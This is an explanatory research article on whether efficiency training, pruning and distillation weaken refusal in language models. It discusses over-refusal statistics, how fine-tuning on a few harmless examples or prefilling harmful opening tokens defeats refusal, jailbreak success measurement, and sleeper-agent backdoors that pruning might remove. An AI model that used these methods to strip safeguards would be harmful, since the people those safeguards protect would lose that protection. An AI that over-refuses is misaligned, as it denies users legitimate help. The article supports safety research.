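# How efficiency losses in training can conflict with safety behaviour in language models

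## Auxiliary losses and rarely triggered safety behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An efficiency objective is a training objective meant to make the model cheaper to train or run. An alignment objective is one meant to make the model behave as its developers intend, which includes following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Training on either kind of objective adjusts the same set of numbers, the model's weights, so a gain in efficiency could undo some of the alignment.

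The worry centres on rarely triggered safety behaviour, meaning behaviour that only a small share of inputs calls for. Refusal is the most studied case. Users notice within hours if a model has become worse at everyday tasks, but they may not notice that it has become worse at refusing until someone makes a request it should refuse. Much of the evidence comes from models that engineers compressed after training or ran with shortcuts, so it bears only indirectly on training objectives.

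### Losses, gradients and the coefficient

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at a task, and training changes the model's weights to reduce it. A language model's main loss is usually its error in predicting the next token, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

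Developers who want something besides good prediction can add an auxiliary loss, with a coefficient *a* that sets its weight:

L = L_main + a·L_aux

The coefficient of an auxiliary loss must be chosen carefully. Li, Rothermel and colleagues explain in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) that an auxiliary loss has too little effect if its coefficient is too low, and pulls the model away from its primary task if it comes to dominate. The auxiliary and primary losses also change in size at different rates during training, so a coefficient that suits the start may not suit the end. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 501 billion weights trained with a coefficient of 0.0005 for one auxiliary loss, which the company considered relatively high, and 0.00001 for another. An auxiliary loss with a small coefficient can still have a large influence, because the coefficient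 multiplies a gradient that may be large.

A toy model with two weights shows how the terms can pull against each other. Suppose that at some moment the gradient of the main loss is (2, 1) and the gradient of the auxiliary loss is (−1, 1). Both losses fall if the second weight shrinks. The first weight is the trouble: the main loss falls if it shrinks, the auxiliary loss if it grows. To find what a small step on one loss does to another, multiply the two gradients entry by entry, add the results, and multiply the sum by minus the step size, a first-order rule that *Recon* (2023), a paper on training one network for several tasks, sets out. Here the sum is 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1. A step of size 0.1 on the main loss alone therefore lowers the main loss by 0.5 and raises the auxiliary loss by 0.1. The coefficient decides how the combined step turns out:

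| Coefficient a | Combined gradient | Change in main loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | (1.9, 1.1) | −0.49 | +0.08 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 6 | (−4, 7) | +0.10 | −1.10 |

Between 0.5 and 5 the step lowers both losses. Below that range the auxiliary loss rises, and above it the main loss does.

This is gradient conflict, in which a training step that lowers one loss raises another. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) defined two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative (in the toy case it is about −0.32). They noted that conflict is not harmful by itself, since a step along the summed gradient still lowers the summed loss. They hypothesised that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply,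 so that a step helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients indicate. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) gives further reason not to equate conflict with harm, reporting that conflicting gradients correlated poorly with how well the trained networks performed.

Averages can also hide conflict. In *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026), an experiment on a video generator, the auxiliary gradient conflicted with the main one in 41% to 58% of the last 100 steps across three runs. The average cosine between the two gradients was still within 0.004 of zero, because the steps that helped and the steps that hurt cancelled out.

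The relevant case for safety is an auxiliary loss with a coefficient of zero, which is left out of the total loss but still rises during training. Refusal is often in this position. If a stage of training contains no harmful requests, the loss on refusal examples contributes no gradient, so any effect that stage has on refusal goes uncorrected. The stage may weaken refusal, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the gradients, and only experiments can show which.

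### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train most refusal behaviour into a model after it has learned to predict text. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which pairs harmful requests with written refusals and trains the model to reproduce them. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the loss as −(1/N)·Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ the desired reply and N the number of examples. This is the ordinary prediction loss applied to chosen text. In preference training, the developer supplies one chosen and one rejected reply for each prompt, and the objective makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares the two methods on three open models to find out whether they produce refusal using different internal parts of the model.

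Large developers combine several methods. For Beam, Reflection AI first gave a model the company's written safety policy and had it produce reasoning and answers. It then trained on those answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the behaviour had to come from the weights. Next, it used reinforcement learning, with a judge model scoring replies. The judge passed replies that refused harmful requests or offered safer help instead, as well as replies that answered harmless requests.

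Safety examples made up 1.6% of the supervised data for the model that specialised in safety, and safety tasks carried 5% of the weight in its reinforcement learning. Refusals are just as rare in use. Reflection AI ran 13 models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the models refused between 1.7% and 4.3% of the prompts. WildChat's compilers had already removed toxic prompts, so raw traffic would probably call for more refusals, but some of the refusals must have been mistakes. A fair working estimate is that a few inputs in a hundred call for refusal.

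Rarity matters because training minimises the average loss across all examples. Suppose the model should refuse the request in 2% of examples, and the loss on those examples rises from 1.0 to 1.5, a serious drop in performance. The average loss rises by only 0.01. An improvement of slightly more than 0.01 on the other 98% would cancel that rise, and a developer watching only the average would see nothing wrong.

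The gradients may add to the problem. Chen and colleagues computed them for individual examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. Harmful requests produced gradients that pointed in much the same few directions, while clearly harmless requests produced scattered gradients with little similarity to those. If this holds more widely, everyday training data does little to maintain refusal. A single step on such data should also do little to erode it, though the cumulative effect of many thousands of steps is a separate question.

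### Four efficiency objectives

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A load-balancing loss pushes the router toward using all experts about equally, so that fewer processors are idle or overloaded. The loss is applied during training, mostly in the long first stage on raw text.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. A student smaller than its teacher costs less to run. Distillation often happens at a late stage, after the teacher has learned to refuse certain requests.

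Pruning-aware training prepares a model for the removal of weights, neurons, layers or experts, which reduces memory use and computation. It typically pushes the dispensable ones towards zero. The training takes place before or during the removal, so the remaining weights have time to adapt.

An early-exit objective trains intermediate layers to produce usable outputs. This reduces computation per token only at run time, when the system stops at one of those layers instead of running the whole model.

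### Training losses, compression and run-time shortcuts

It is better to separate the evidence on three things that are often grouped together as "efficiency", since each can harm refusal in a different way and needs a different fix.

A loss active during training changes the weights through its gradient at each step, alongside whatever else the model is learning. This gradient can conflict with those from other training objectives, and a developer can respond by changing the loss's coefficient, the data or the gradients themselves.

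To compress a model after training, an engineer deletes weights or stores them with fewer bits (quantisation), and may choose what to delete by running a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model. This can be done without a loss or gradient, in which case gradient conflict cannot explain any damage. The damage depends instead on whether the deletion happened to remove weights that refusal depended on. Some experiments follow the deletion with further training, which reintroduces a loss.

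Shortcuts taken at run time, such as skipping layers or using fewer experts per token than in training, do not change the model's weights. Switching them off therefore restores the original behaviour, whereas a bad training run cannot be undone this way. Some shortcuts cannot change behaviour even while they are on. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, and the standard check exactly preserves the large model's output probabilities.

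Beam has all three, since Reflection AI trained it with auxiliary losses, offers it at lower numerical precision, and supplies a drafting model of 1.93 billion weights for speculative decoding. On the company's own safety tests, the full-precision model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the 8-bit version 89.7%, and a still more compact version 88.5%. This is good evidence that lowering this model's precision did not damage refusal. The results can't show how the auxiliary losses affected refusal, because all three versions descend from a model trained with them. Testing that would require training the model twice, with and without the losses, which hardly anyone can afford at this scale.

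Engineers can balance the load on experts in several ways, and "load balancing weakens refusal" would be a different claim for each. They can add an auxiliary loss during training. They can also rearrange the work across requests once the model is in service, as *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out. The same paper analyses a third method, which makes small adjustments to a bias attached to each expert during training. This method uses no loss, so it adds nothing to the gradient.

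### Measures of safety behaviour

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Early studies identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can overcount or undercount them. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching on a mixed set of 7,664 prompts gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%. About half of all Opus 5's refusals came from a separate classifier that stopped the prompt before it reached the model, so no efficiency objective applied to the model could weaken them.

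The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the harmful result the attacker wanted. An attack is usually a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a model's refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that comparisons of this rate easily go wrong, because it depends on the choice of prompts, on how the tester combines repeated attempts, and on the judge that decides which attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeds at least once in 87% of cases. The judge matters most when true successes are rare. If 2% of attacks really succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 6.7%, mostly from false positives. A comparison between a model and its compressed version is reliable only if both are tested with the same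 prompts, the same number of attempts and a judge that errs equally on both.

The harmfulness score is the percentage of a model's responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judges unsafe. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) take the prompts from the public test set JailbreakBench and use Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier. A response can be neither a refusal nor unsafe, so the score can't be calculated from the refusal rate. For example, heavy compression can leave a model producing nonsense, which lowers its refusal rate without making it more useful to someone planning a poisoning.

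Over-refusal is declining harmless requests. *RISA* (2026) formally defines it as refusing a prompt whose correct label is "answer" rather than "refuse". It usually affects prompts that only look dangerous, such as questions about defensive security or fictional crimes. Refusal training tends to cause it. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training made two open models resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Commercial models show the same trade-off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in tests of its coding agent that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often.

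A refusal rate on its own is therefore weak evidence, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can also change with model size. When Reflection AI enlarged its safety-trained model from 100 to 501 billion weights and kept the data and method the same, over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests dropped by 3.1%. If that result carries over to other models, some of the damage from shrinking a model might be extra refusals of harmless requests, which a test made up only of dangerous prompts would miss.

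## The view that efficiency objectives erode safety

The case against efficiency objectives rests on how seldom a model needs to refuse. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. An efficiency objective contributes to the gradient in every batch of training data.
2. Few inputs call for refusal, so few training tokens bear on it.
3. Behaviour that contributes little to the main loss can change a great deal at almost no cost to that loss.
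4. Developers judge a model mostly by average scores, which barely move when rare behaviour changes.

If all four hold, an efficiency objective could gradually weaken refusal over a long training run without anyone noticing, even though the objective has nothing to do with safety. The argument fits auxiliary losses best, such as those for load balancing, early exit and pruning-aware training. It fits distillation less well, because the teacher's outputs are the training signal and may include refusals.

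### The exposure in numbers

In a hypothetical batch of 4 million tokens where 1 in 10,000 bears on refusal, 400 tokens contribute a gradient that sustains refusal. A load-balancing loss, which is an efficiency objective, depends on where the router sends every token, so all 4 million contribute to its gradient, 10,000 times as many as for refusal.

That ratio exaggerates the danger because it leaves out the coefficient. The main loss is an average over the batch, so the refusal tokens enter the combined gradient with a weight of 400/4,000,000, or 0.0001. The efficiency loss enters with its coefficient, *a*. To compare the two, assume that the refusal tokens' average gradient is as large as the efficiency loss's gradient, that the two point in exactly opposite directions, and that the other 3,999,600 tokens have no effect along that line. The efficiency loss then wins whenever *a* is above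 0.0001:

| Coefficient a | Strength of the efficiency pull relative to the refusal pull |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 times |
| 0.0005 | 5 times |
| 0.0001 | equal |
| 0.00001 | one-tenth |

Reflection AI's coefficients for two of Beam's auxiliary losses, 0.0005 and 0.00001, fall on opposite sides of the line.

The break-even coefficient is refusal's share of the tokens. Safety examples make up 1.6% of the supervised data for Beam's safety specialist. If refusal had the same share of the tokens, the break-even coefficient would be 0.016, and refusal would easily outweigh both of those losses. In a stage with no refusal examples, the break-even coefficient is zero, so any positive coefficient is enough for an efficiency loss to outweigh refusal. Refusal is exposed to the load-balancing loss whenever a model trains on general text after learning to refuse.

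The conflict is worst when the efficiency gradient points exactly opposite to the refusal gradient. A model with a billion weights has a billion independent directions, so a gradient that points at random has only about 1/√1,000,000,000, or 0.00003, of its length along the direction that matters for refusal. With a coefficient of 0.01, the efficiency pull would then fall from 100 times the refusal pull to about one three-hundredth of it. Load-balancing gradients can interfere with other parts of training, but for this argument to hold, they must consistently oppose refusal in particular.

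The two gradients also cannot stay equal in size. For a single token, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the model's score for the correct token is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Its size is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.5 when p is 0.5, so the gradient from the 400 tokens grows as refusal weakens. If the efficiency loss has a constant gradient of size 1 before it is multiplied by its coefficient a, p settles where 0.0001·(1 − p) = a. This gives p = 0.9 when a is 0.00001 and p = 0.5 when a is 0.00005. When a is above 0.0001, the equation has no solution and p keeps falling.

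Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, give another reason to expect large gradients from rare examples. They proved that at a minimum of the average loss, the smaller of two groups of examples has an average gradient at least as large as the bigger group's, because the two groups' total gradients cancel. For 400 tokens to balance 3,999,600, their average gradient must be 9,999 times as large, unless both are zero. Rare tokens may therefore resist a push from another objective better than we would expect from their number.

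### Evidence from weight decay

The closest measured analogue to step 3 comes from weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights slightly at every training step. Developers use it to stabilise training, not to save computation, but like an efficiency loss, it acts on every batch whatever the text is about. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models of 270 million to 3 billion weights on film reviews and varied the strength of the decay. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average loss from 0.051 to 0.068. A balanced loss, which counted every token in the vocabulary equally regardless of frequency, rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Loss on the most frequent tokens, which occurred some 20,000 times or more, barely rose.

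This supports step 3, but per-token accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%. Losses this low suggest that the models had nearly memorised the reviews, and stronger decay mostly made them less confident about rare words without making their predictions wrong. A refusal that became less probable but remained the most likely reply would look the same in ordinary use, though a jailbreak might overcome it more easily.

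*Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) tests a theory that when the main loss does not pull weights consistently in either direction, their typical size depends on the optimiser's settings, not the data. Under this theory, such weights settle near √(η/2λ) if weight decay is applied, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, and keep growing if it is not. In small networks built for the test, one group of decayed weights settled within 8% of the predicted size. The paper also studies OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers applied weight decay to everything except the input embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. In the public one-billion-weight model, the typical size of the weights in this table grew from 0.020 to 0.153 over 300,000 steps.

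The growth made older versions of the model slower to learn a new vocabulary, a slowdown that the main loss did not measure. Of the four decay settings Nakatsuka and Kubo compared, the one with the best prediction loss also showed the largest slowdown. However, older versions relearned as fast as young ones once the researchers rescaled the learning rate and chose a better starting table, so their ability to learn was intact. A model could likewise seem to have lost a rarely used behaviour that a little retraining would bring back.

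*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a clear example for step 4. Enlarging the vocabulary of a model with 85 million weights lowered its loss on the 2,500 most frequent words but raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss fell, so a developer who tracked only that number would have recorded an improvement.

### Compressed image classifiers

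Concern about rare cases predates chatbots. In 2019, Sara Hooker and other researchers found that pruning an image classifier could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged while disproportionately harming its performance on a small subset of images, which tended to be atypical or of kinds underrepresented in the data.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) then tested whether the harm fell on under-represented groups of people in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They used CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity portraits, to train networks to decide whether a person was blond. They removed between 30% and 99% of the weights during training, and trained 30 models at each level to average out chance differences between runs. Removing 95% of the weights lowered mean accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. Yet false positives (non-blond people labelled blond) rose by 49.54% for men and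 6.32% for women, relative to the unpruned models. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. The researchers concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes" to preserve the average.

The study's other numbers fit that conclusion less well. The false positive rate for men started at 0.93%, so the rise took it only to about 1.4%. These errors occur only among men who are not blond, a large group. Blond men, the rare group, can only be misclassified as false negatives. Those rose by 8.41% for men and 40.30% for women, although the men's rate was already 62.65% before pruning. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The study is strong evidence that a steady average can hide uneven changes, but weaker evidence that pruning harms the rarest cases most.

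It also measured how many images changed label. Storing weights in 8 bits reduced accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points, but the majority label from the compressed models differed from that of the original models on about 400 test images. Images with rare attributes were over-represented among those that changed. Because there were only two labels, a change could correct a mistake as well as introduce one, which is partly why average accuracy moved so little.

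Tran and colleagues later offered a theory of the unevenness. They showed that the extra loss pruning causes for a group *a* has an upper limit:

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖·‖Δθ‖ + ½·λ(H_a)·‖Δθ‖² + smaller terms

Here ‖g_a‖ is the length of the group's gradient, ‖Δθ‖ is how far pruning moves the weights, and λ(H_a) measures how sharply the group's loss curves. The large gradients of small groups help them during training but make them vulnerable to pruning, which moves the weights without following any gradient. On a set of face photographs, accuracy for the largest ethnic group (42% of the images) held steady or rose as pruning increased, while accuracy for the smallest (7%) dropped steeply. The formula gives only an upper limit on the harm, so it can show which groups are exposed but not that they will be harmed.

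Better methods can avoid much of the harm. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) returned to CelebA, trained for longer, and removed the smallest weights across the whole network instead of a fixed share from each layer. They also had each network predict all 40 labelled attributes at once. Bias did not increase substantially until 90% to 95% of the weights were removed. This weakens step 3, because the damage depends on the method, but the same experiments support step 4. At 99.5% pruning, the networks were more accurate than the unpruned ones (91.1% against 90.4%) but clearly more biased. They also predicted the less common value of each attribute only 81% as often as it occurred, down from 90%.

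### Rare facts in compressed language models

If rare behaviour always disappeared first, compressed language models should lose obscure facts before famous ones. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found roughly this pattern. Pruned models lost knowledge of particular characters and roles faster than broad academic knowledge, though the gap was modest in models compressed only by lowering numerical precision.

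*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, using questions from PopQA, which sorts facts by popularity. After compression, the models still answered questions about famous subjects most accurately, but they kept a larger proportion of their correct answers about obscure ones. After mild compression that deleted 5% of its layers, one model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones. Part of the explanation may be that the models could answer few of the obscure questions to begin with, and that those few were unusually easy. The pattern was also less consistent on a second test. Even so, this is the most direct evidence against assuming that rarity alone makes something vulnerable to harm.

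Wu and colleagues' results still support step 4. Mild compression left standard scores nearly intact but made 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers wrong. On a test of gender stereotypes, pruning one model changed its overall bias score by 2.2 percentage points but its score for the word "secretary" by 53.1. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) warns that tolerance to compression at one model size is not enough to infer similar tolerance at another. Most of the experiments described here used small models, so they may understate or overstate the problem in large ones.

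### Pruning by general statistics

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning directly to refusal. Pruning methods usually rank weights by a general statistic, such as their size or estimated contribution to the prediction loss. Safety training accounts for a tiny part of what a model has learned, so weights that matter only for refusal would score low. On this account, pruning breaks up the safety-relevant parts of the model but leaves it able to write fluent text.

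The arithmetic is sound for methods that rank weights by their effect on the average loss. Suppose removing weight A raises the loss on refusal tokens by 5, a catastrophic amount, and changes nothing else, while removing weight B raises the loss on every token by a trivial 0.001. If 1 in 10,000 calibration tokens bears on refusal, removing A raises the average loss by 0.0005, half as much as removing B, so the method removes A first.

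When weights are ranked by size, the argument also requires a link between rarity and small weights. Nakatsuka and Kubo's theory offers a possible link, since it predicts that under weight decay, the embedding rows of tokens absent from most batches settle at a smaller size than those of common tokens. It is a guess that the same applies to weights used for refusal. Both versions of the argument also assume that refusal depends on weights that general ability doesn't need, but a model might refuse using the same parts it needs to understand the request.

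Huang and colleagues compared six small models at full precision and at 4 bits, using 10 malicious prompts. They did not test pruning. The number of refusals stayed the same in three models, rose by one in two, and fell by one in the other. One of the unchanged models was a 4-bit version in both conditions. With 10 prompts, a single answer changes the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have detected only a collapse in refusals, which did not occur.

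### What would refute each step

| Step | Standing | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The objective acts in every batch | True by construction for an auxiliary loss that stays switched on; the strength of its pull needs measuring | Its gradient falls to nearly zero early in training, for instance once the experts carry equal loads, and stays there |
| 2. Few tokens bear on refusal | Measured for user prompts and some fine-tuning data; inferred for general training text | Training on ordinary text, with no refusals in it, reliably maintains refusal |
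| 3. Rare behaviour changes cheaply | Measured for rare words under weight decay and some groups under pruning, with contrary results for rare facts; inferred for refusal | Refusal holds steady as developers raise the efficiency coefficient, even to the point where the main loss suffers |
| 4. Average scores miss the change | Measured for rare words, individual facts and social groups; inferred for refusal | Every substantial fall in refusal comes with a clear fall in ordinary test scores |

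The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the four steps, that the change makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests. A defender of the view can reply that safety training tuned refusal carefully, so an arbitrary change is more likely to worsen it than improve it. But a change can worsen refusal by making a model refuse too much as well as too little. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) examined language models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. Light pruning did little harm, and heavier pruning made the models lose the details of a command before its general intent. Deep pruning could make them over-refuse. An efficiency objective that had this effect on a chatbot would satisfy all four steps and make the chatbot less useful, but no more willing to help with harmful requests.

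## The view that the harm comes from elsewhere, and the view that efficiency pressure helps

If a model refuses less after its developers make it cheaper to run, the efficiency objective may be incidental. On one view, almost any further training, or any loss of capacity, would have done the same damage. Another view holds that efficiency pressure can make a model safer, because it also removes rarely used behaviour that nobody wants, such as responses that an attacker has planted.

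### Refusal lost to harmless training data

Refusal can weaken even when training has no efficiency objective. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, using the ordinary prediction loss. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies.

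Later models show the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on only 100 Alpaca examples, or 25 steps at the paper's settings, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that even training on primary-school maths problems substantially weakened refusal in two models it examines.

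Gradient conflict explains part of this. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Guo and colleagues instead picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. After training on these, Llama still gave unsafe replies to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%, and in one version of the model its low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. Conflict between individual examples and refusal therefore seems to worsen the damage but not to be necessary for it. Other explanations don't require conflict at the outset. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews the explanation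 that safe models occupy a "basin" of weight settings and that training for a different task can push them out of it. In a mixture-of-experts model, harmless training can also cause routing drift.

To test whether the data causes the harm, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same examples for the same number of steps, one with the efficiency loss and one with its coefficient set to zero. Only the difference in refusal between the copies can be attributed to the efficiency loss.

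Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, come close to this control for distillation. They trained three small chat models on Dolly, another public set of harmless instructions. One copy of each learned only from the written answers. For the other, imitating a larger teacher made up half the loss. The table gives attack success rates on two public sets of harmful requests:

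| Student and test | Before training | Written answers only | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |

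For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, plain training did at least as much harm as distillation, as we would expect if the efficiency objective were incidental. Llama's result on HarmBench is the clearest exception, since distillation added 17 percentage points. Training on text without the special formatting tokens that mark who is speaking changed Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench far more than switching the loss did. Without those tokens, the rate was 28.7% after plain training and 19.2% after distillation.

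### Refusal in the first few tokens

Training on harmless data may undo refusal so quickly because safety training changes little in the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In the version of Llama-2 without safety training, starting each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. That model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to supply the opening.

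The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.45. Training that cuts the first number to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged lowers the product to 0.0009, and the model looks safe. If an attacker can write the first token, the rest still follows with probability 0.9. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

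Standard safety training gives a model little reason to learn safe behaviour beyond the first few tokens of a response. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the gradient of safety training stays concentrated on the early tokens from one training step to the next.

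If fine-tuning does its damage at these tokens, protecting them should preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying each token's usual gradient by

w = 2σ(β·Δ)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, Δ is the log-probability the original model gave the token minus the log-probability the model gives it now, and β sets the strictness. The weight w starts at 1. Once training has doubled a token's probability, w is 0.4 if β is 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.97 if β is 0.1, the value for every token after the fifth. After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 23.4% of the time. With the early tokens protected it did so 3.2% of the time, and its summaries were nearly as good.

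This is strong evidence for Llama-2, but the same fine-tuning hardly affected Google's Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8% to 2.0% with no protection. The depth of refusal also depends on how the developer trains the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, yet *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting preference data in stages made models suppress unsafe text more strongly at tokens 20 to 100, where its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), training a model to reason about safety before answering changed its predictions throughout the reply. A model whose refusals are shallow may still recognise harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal of harmfulness grew clearer as a harmful reply went on, but it appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's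 turn.

To test whether shallow refusal explains the damage from efficiency training, a researcher could apply the same efficiency objective to an ordinary model and to one with deeper refusal. Qi and colleagues made a model of the second kind by training Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, attacks that started the model's reply with five harmful tokens succeeded in only 2.8% of cases. If the deepened model kept its refusals through efficiency training and the ordinary one lost them, the remedy would be to improve safety training, whatever the efficiency objective.

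### General decline

A smaller model may be worse at everything, including recognising dangerous requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen refusal through distillation that weakened it instead. Reasoning scores also fell in every model, and the paper attributes most of the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning.

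Size alone predicts safety poorly, however. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models of different sizes that share a training method, along with distilled versions of the same base model, and concludes that how a model is trained after the first stage matters most. Distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut resistance to attacks to near zero, while another distillation method reduced it only moderately. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small model, among the three safest of 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion weights. The three safest are all mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that load balancing does not severely damage safety, although finished models differ in too many ways for the ranking to be conclusive.

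The right control for a compressed model is an ordinary small model with the same safety training and similar scores on general tests. If the compressed model refuses less than this control, it has lost something beyond general ability. It could also refuse more, since moderate pruning sometimes raises refusal rates.

### Pruning and planted behaviour

The first argument for efficiency pressure is that it could remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that in one kind, known as sleeper agents, the trigger can be as innocuous as the current year, so the model passes ordinary safety tests. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), deliberately planted backdoors can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. But a backdoor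 is inactive on nearly all text, so pruning the parts of the model that ordinary text doesn't use ought to remove it, even if nobody knows the trigger.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of pruning a language model to defend against backdoors. Each method repeatedly removed the least informative attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and the researchers monitored accuracy on ordinary data to avoid removing too many. Choosing heads by their gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, but two other methods did better against triggers based on writing style.

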